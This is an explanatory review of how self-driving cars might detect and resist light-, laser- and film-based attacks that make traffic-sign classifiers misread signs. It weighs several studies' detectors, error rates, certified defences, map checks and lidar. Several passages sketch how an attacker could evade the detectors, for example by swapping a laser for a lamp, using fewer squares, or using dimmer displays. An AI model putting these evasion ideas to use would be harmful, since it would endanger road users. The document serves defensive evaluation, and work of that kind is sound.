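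Sato and colleagues search for the grainy speckle of laser light. Their software keeps only the colours that the laser spot had in the outdoor tests, such as orange by day. It then filters out smooth areas and raises an alarm if fine grain remains in more than 1% of the selected area.

They tested this on 75 attacked and 75 clean pictures taken by day, and the same number taken by night. Two false alarms in the 75 clean daytime pictures are consistent with a true rate from 0.3% to 9%. The pictures showed only stop signs and speed limit signs. American roadworks signs are orange, so by day only their lack of grain would keep them from setting off the alarm, and dirt or worn sheeting could look grainy.

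The film attack covers a sign with small squares, so Zimmer and colleagues detect it by counting shapes. They use Segment Anything, a general-purpose network that outlines each separate region of a picture, and treat the sign as attacked if the count exceeds a threshold. The best threshold was 22 shapes with a stationary camera but 9 from a moving car, probably because the signs in the pictures from the car were often smaller. A real car would therefore have to adjust the threshold to the size of the sign. The researchers chose both thresholds using the same pictures on which they report the results, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is.

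The spinning display leaves an overexposed white area in the picture. At its edge, green drops below the maximum before red and blue do, which creates a magenta fringe. Kühr and colleagues' software finds each white area and checks whether the pixels around it have very high values more often in red and blue than in green. The fringe depends on the sensor, so an engineer would have to adapt the check to each camera model.

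The software found the 15-centimetre display in 98% of frames, the 10-centimetre one in 66% and the 20-centimetre one in 55%. Kühr and colleagues write that detection gets worse for smaller displays, but size does not explain these results well.

### False alarms on the road

Zimmer and colleagues summarise their detector with the F1 score, which counts missed attacks and false alarms together:

F1 = 2 × *TP* / (2 × *TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

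*TP* is the number of attacked pictures the detector finds, *FP* the number of clean pictures it flags, and *FN* the number of attacked pictures it misses. A perfect detector scores 100%. With a stationary camera, the detector found about 392 of 400 attacked pictures and flagged none of 54 clean ones, for a score of 99%. From a moving car, it found about 865 of 1158 attacked pictures and flagged 16 of 476 clean ones, for a score of 85%.

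The score depends on the share of pictures that show an attack. Most did here, but almost none would on real roads. If one sign in 10,000 were under attack and the car checked one picture of each sign, the moving-car rates would produce about 450 false alarms for every correct one.

Kühr and colleagues recorded two false alarms in about 27,000 clean frames. A camera taking 30 frames a second records 108,000 frames an hour, so at the same rate a car would have about eight false alarms an hour.

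This figure is very uncertain because neighbouring frames are not independent. The 27,000 frames are only 15 minutes of video at that frame rate, from a handful of test scenes. Both false alarms came from the stop sign recordings, and if they were in neighbouring frames they count as one event, which would halve the rate. Even two separate events in 15 minutes are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from one to about 29 an hour. The test scenes also lacked the neon signs, brake lights and low sun found in real traffic.

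A car could wait for several flagged frames before it acts. Of the 90 daytime frames in a three-second approach, the laser detector would flag about 86 during a real attack but only two or three without one, so a majority vote would easily separate the two cases. The vote would still give a false alarm if an unusual sign set off the detector in every frame.

### Attackers who know about the detector

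None of the four studies reports testing its detector against an attacker who tries to avoid it. Sato and colleagues did not evaluate ordinary patch detectors because attackers can adapt to them, but their own speckle detector has the same weakness. An attacker could avoid it by replacing the laser with a lamp. Zimmer and colleagues point out that their lamp's light does not produce the strong speckle the detector needs.

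A pattern of 16 squares might also evade the shape counter by staying below its threshold of 22 shapes, and such patterns succeeded more often than not in a digital test. The colour detector checks only overexposed areas, so it would ignore a dimmer display, but it is unknown whether such a display would still fool the classifiers. A strong enough second infrared lamp, aimed at the road, might supply the missing reflection that the lamp detector looks for.

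A detector can be useful even if an attacker can avoid it, because avoiding it restricts the attack. Patterns of 16 squares, for example, were much less reliable than patterns of 192. Using several detectors would restrict the attacker further, but their false alarms would add up.

### Training and input cleaning

Adversarial training adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data. In its general form, the engineer looks for network weights *θ* that minimise

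E[ max *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) ]

where *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label and *L* the network's error. The maximum is over all the alterations *δ* that the engineer chose to include, so the network practises on the worst of them. It may not learn to resist alterations of other kinds.

Zimmer and colleagues tested adversarial training against their film attack in a digital simulation at 10 lux. The training reduced the untargeted attack's success rate from 95% to 63% and hardly affected how well the network read clean signs. They cite the original version of the method, which makes small changes throughout the picture. If they used it, training on infrared patterns might work better. Training against flickering light would require many pictures with stripes and could make the network worse at reading ordinary signs.

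Input cleaning is meant to remove the alteration before the network receives the picture. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a three-by-three neighbourhood, a single bright pixel disappears because the middle value comes from the eight darker pixels around it. A laser spot 10 pixels wide remains, since most of its pixels have only bright neighbours. An isolated square of two by two pixels would also disappear, but several squares side by side would not.

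In Zimmer and colleagues' test, two such filters reduced the attack's success rate to 62% and 68%. They conclude that their shape counter works much better, because only 25% of attacks from the moving car got past it. However, they tested the filters and adversarial training on simulated attacks in very dim light, and the shape counter on real pictures at about 1000 lux, so the numbers are not directly comparable. They also do not say whether the search for patterns used the defended network. If it did not, an attacker who queried that network could probably succeed more often.

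In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested nine common defences, including median filtering, image compression and added noise, on four networks trained on German signs. One of their attacks simulates visible light on a sign, such as sunlight or headlights. Under this attack, the defence lowered accuracy in 30 of the 36 combinations, though sometimes negligibly. Median filtering lowered the accuracy of all four networks by 2.5 to 7.5 percentage points, and also lowered their accuracy on clean signs.

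One defence uses written descriptions of signs to train the sign classifier. Before training, one network describes each type of sign in words, and another turns the descriptions into lists of numbers. During training, the classifier learns to produce similar numbers from pictures of the signs. This is meant to make it rely more on a sign's overall appearance, such as an octagon with a red background, and less on details that light can disturb. The car does not need the language networks after training.

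This improved accuracy under the light attack by 1 to 4 points on German signs and by up to 13 points on American ones. The four networks still misread 21% to 25% of the attacked German signs. MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed the attacks against another network and did not adapt them to the defended ones. An attacker who adapted them would probably succeed more often.

Other software finds a suspicious area of the image and removes it. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested three such defences against attacks made with an image generator. The defence that seemed to protect least had little effect on the recognition of ordinary signs, with 97% still detected. A defence that removes more of the image may also remove part of a real sign.

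### Why certified defences fail on signs

A certified patch defence mathematically guarantees that the software gives the correct label whatever the attacker puts in the altered area, as long as that area is small enough. This holds even if the attacker knows about the defence. The guarantee covers only pictures that pass a test in advance.

Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, a leading defence of this kind. It works roughly as follows:

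1. The software makes many copies of the picture and covers a different part of each with a mask. The masks are large enough, and overlap enough, that at least one completely covers any patch up to a chosen size.
2. The classifier labels every copy. If the labels all agree, the software accepts that label.
3. If some copies disagree with the majority, the software adds a second mask to each of them, in every position. If a copy keeps its label throughout, its first mask has probably removed the patch, so the software accepts that label. Otherwise, it follows the majority.

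The guarantee applies if the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. This is often true of a photograph of a dog, which is still recognisable with an ear and a paw covered, but on a speed limit sign a mask can hide the digit that distinguishes 35 from 85.

An infrared spot also violates the assumption that the defender knows the patch's maximum size. A large sticker would attract attention, but people cannot see the spot, so an attacker can enlarge it as far as the laser's power allows. Zimmer and colleagues' pattern spreads over the whole sign, so masking it would also mask the sign.

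Sato and colleagues simulated laser spots about 10 pixels wide on stop signs and speed limit signs. They used two mask settings, designed for patches 9 and 12 pixels wide. The table shows averages over four combinations of sign and classifier. "Certified" means the labels agreed under every pair of masks.

| Result | Clean signs, 9 pixels | Clean signs, 12 pixels | Attacked signs, 9 pixels | Attacked signs, 12 pixels |
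|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without PatchCleanser | 95% | 95% | 29% | 29% |
| Correct with PatchCleanser | 82% | 66% | 4% | 4% |
| Correct label certified | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong label certified | 13% | 29% | 54% | 71% |

The study's headline mis-certification rate of 33.5% is the average of 13% and 54%, which weights clean and attacked signs equally. With the larger setting, the same average is 50%. Most signs on the road are clean, so the rates for clean signs matter more in everyday driving. Those rates are based on few pictures, apparently 14 for each combination.

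PatchCleanser sometimes caused the error itself. In one combination, the laser spot was too small to fool the classifier, which labelled every attacked stop sign correctly. With PatchCleanser, it labelled none correctly, and PatchCleanser certified a wrong label for 90% of the signs. In one example, the masks hid so much of the lettering that the classifier labelled all 36 masked copies as yield signs.

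These results show that the guarantee covers very few traffic signs, and at the larger setting it covered no clean signs. They do not disprove the guarantee, which excludes signs that the classifier misreads under the masks.

### Consistency over time

A sign does not change its type as a car approaches, so software can treat a changing label as a warning. This check is most useful against unstable attacks, such as stripes that drift across the sign.

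Zimmer and colleagues argue that checking for consistency between frames would do little against their film attack. In their best video, the software read the false speed limit in all but one frame, which looks like an ordinary reading with one error. They did not test the attack against an existing consistency check, partly because the code was unavailable or hard to adapt.

The weaker attack results would look more suspicious. At 30 km/h, the stop sign attack failed to produce the attacker's chosen speed limit in about eight of 54 frames. If the classifier normally misreads 1% of frames, only about 0.5 of the 54 should disagree on average. Real errors cluster when the picture is blurred, so the software would need a higher threshold than this comparison suggests.

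The GhostStripe study came closest to testing a consistency check against an attacker who expects one. The attack's flickering light keeps the label steady, and the more precise version usually escaped a simulated monitor set to a tolerable false alarm rate.

A changing label also does not show which reading is correct. Ordinary software often gives later readings more weight, because a nearby sign is easier to read. An attack that works only at close range, after a few correct readings from far away, could look like the normal correction of an early mistake.

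### Checking signs against a map

A map does not depend on light, so an attacker cannot defeat it by changing the pattern on a sign, even if they know the vehicle uses one. But detailed maps are expensive to make and keep up to date, and they often lack temporary signs.

The benefit of checking signs against a map depends on what the car does when the map and the camera differ. If the car always follows the map, it ignores real temporary speed limits at roadworks, and if it always follows the camera, the map does not help. It could instead obey whichever is stricter. A car that misreads a stop sign as "priority road" would then still stop, provided the stop sign is on the map.

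The stricter rule has two gaps. An attacker can still slow the car by making a 100 km/h sign read as 30, which could be dangerous on a fast road. An attacker can also target a temporary sign. If the map gives the usual limit of 100 km/h and the light makes a temporary 50 km/h sign read as 100, the map and the camera both give the wrong limit.

### What lidar and radar can confirm

Domeke points out that the pulsed torch does not affect lidar or radar, so these sensors may still detect a pedestrian who disappears from the camera's picture. They may also detect objects hidden by laser stripes and show that false objects created by infrared lamps are not there.

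Lidar can usually confirm that a sign exists, because the sign is a flat panel beside the road and its reflective surface returns a strong signal. Reading the sign is much harder. If a lidar measures a point every 0.1 degrees horizontally and every 0.2 degrees vertically, the points at 30 metres are about 5 centimetres apart horizontally and 10 vertically. A sign 75 centimetres wide is then about 14 points across and 7 high. The strokes of a digit are only a few centimetres wide and fall between the points.

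Lidar also does not measure colour. It records how strongly the sign reflects the laser's single wavelength, and paints that look different to people may reflect it equally well.

A sign's outline could expose some false labels. Even a few dozen points can distinguish an octagonal stop sign from a diamond-shaped priority road sign. They could hardly distinguish a stop sign from a round European speed limit sign, and the outline doesn't help when an attack changes one speed limit into another.

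Domeke also warns that a car may keep relying on a spoiled picture if the camera reports no fault. The study did not test a car that combines sensors, so it does not show whether lidar or radar would correct the error. An attacker who knows about the lidar could also try to attack it, but would need a different kind of light attack and would have to make the two errors match.

### What the car should do after an alarm

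Hardened networks raise no alarm, so the car acts on their output. Detectors and cross-checks leave the car with a sign it cannot trust. Wang and colleagues propose alerting the driver, which is reasonable in a car with an attentive driver but not in a driverless one. Even attentive drivers would soon ignore an alert that gives a false alarm every seven and a half minutes.

Braking hard whenever the detector goes off would be worse, because an attacker could then stop the car with any light that triggers the detector, without having to fool the classifier. A false alarm on a motorway could also cause a rear-end collision.

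A more cautious response would use the alarm only to reject the suspect reading. The car could keep watching for about half a second, then use the map or a second camera to identify the sign. If neither helped, it could slow down gently and ask the driver to take over. A driverless car would have to treat the sign as a possible stop sign if its outline was consistent with one.

This leaves the car enough time to stop if the alarm comes early. A car at 50 km/h that first detects a stop sign from 30 metres away travels about 7 metres in half a second. It can stop in the remaining 23 metres by braking at about 4.2 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. If the detector works only within 15 metres, as it might when distant signs are too small to analyse, the car has about 8 metres left, and even hard braking would not stop it in time.
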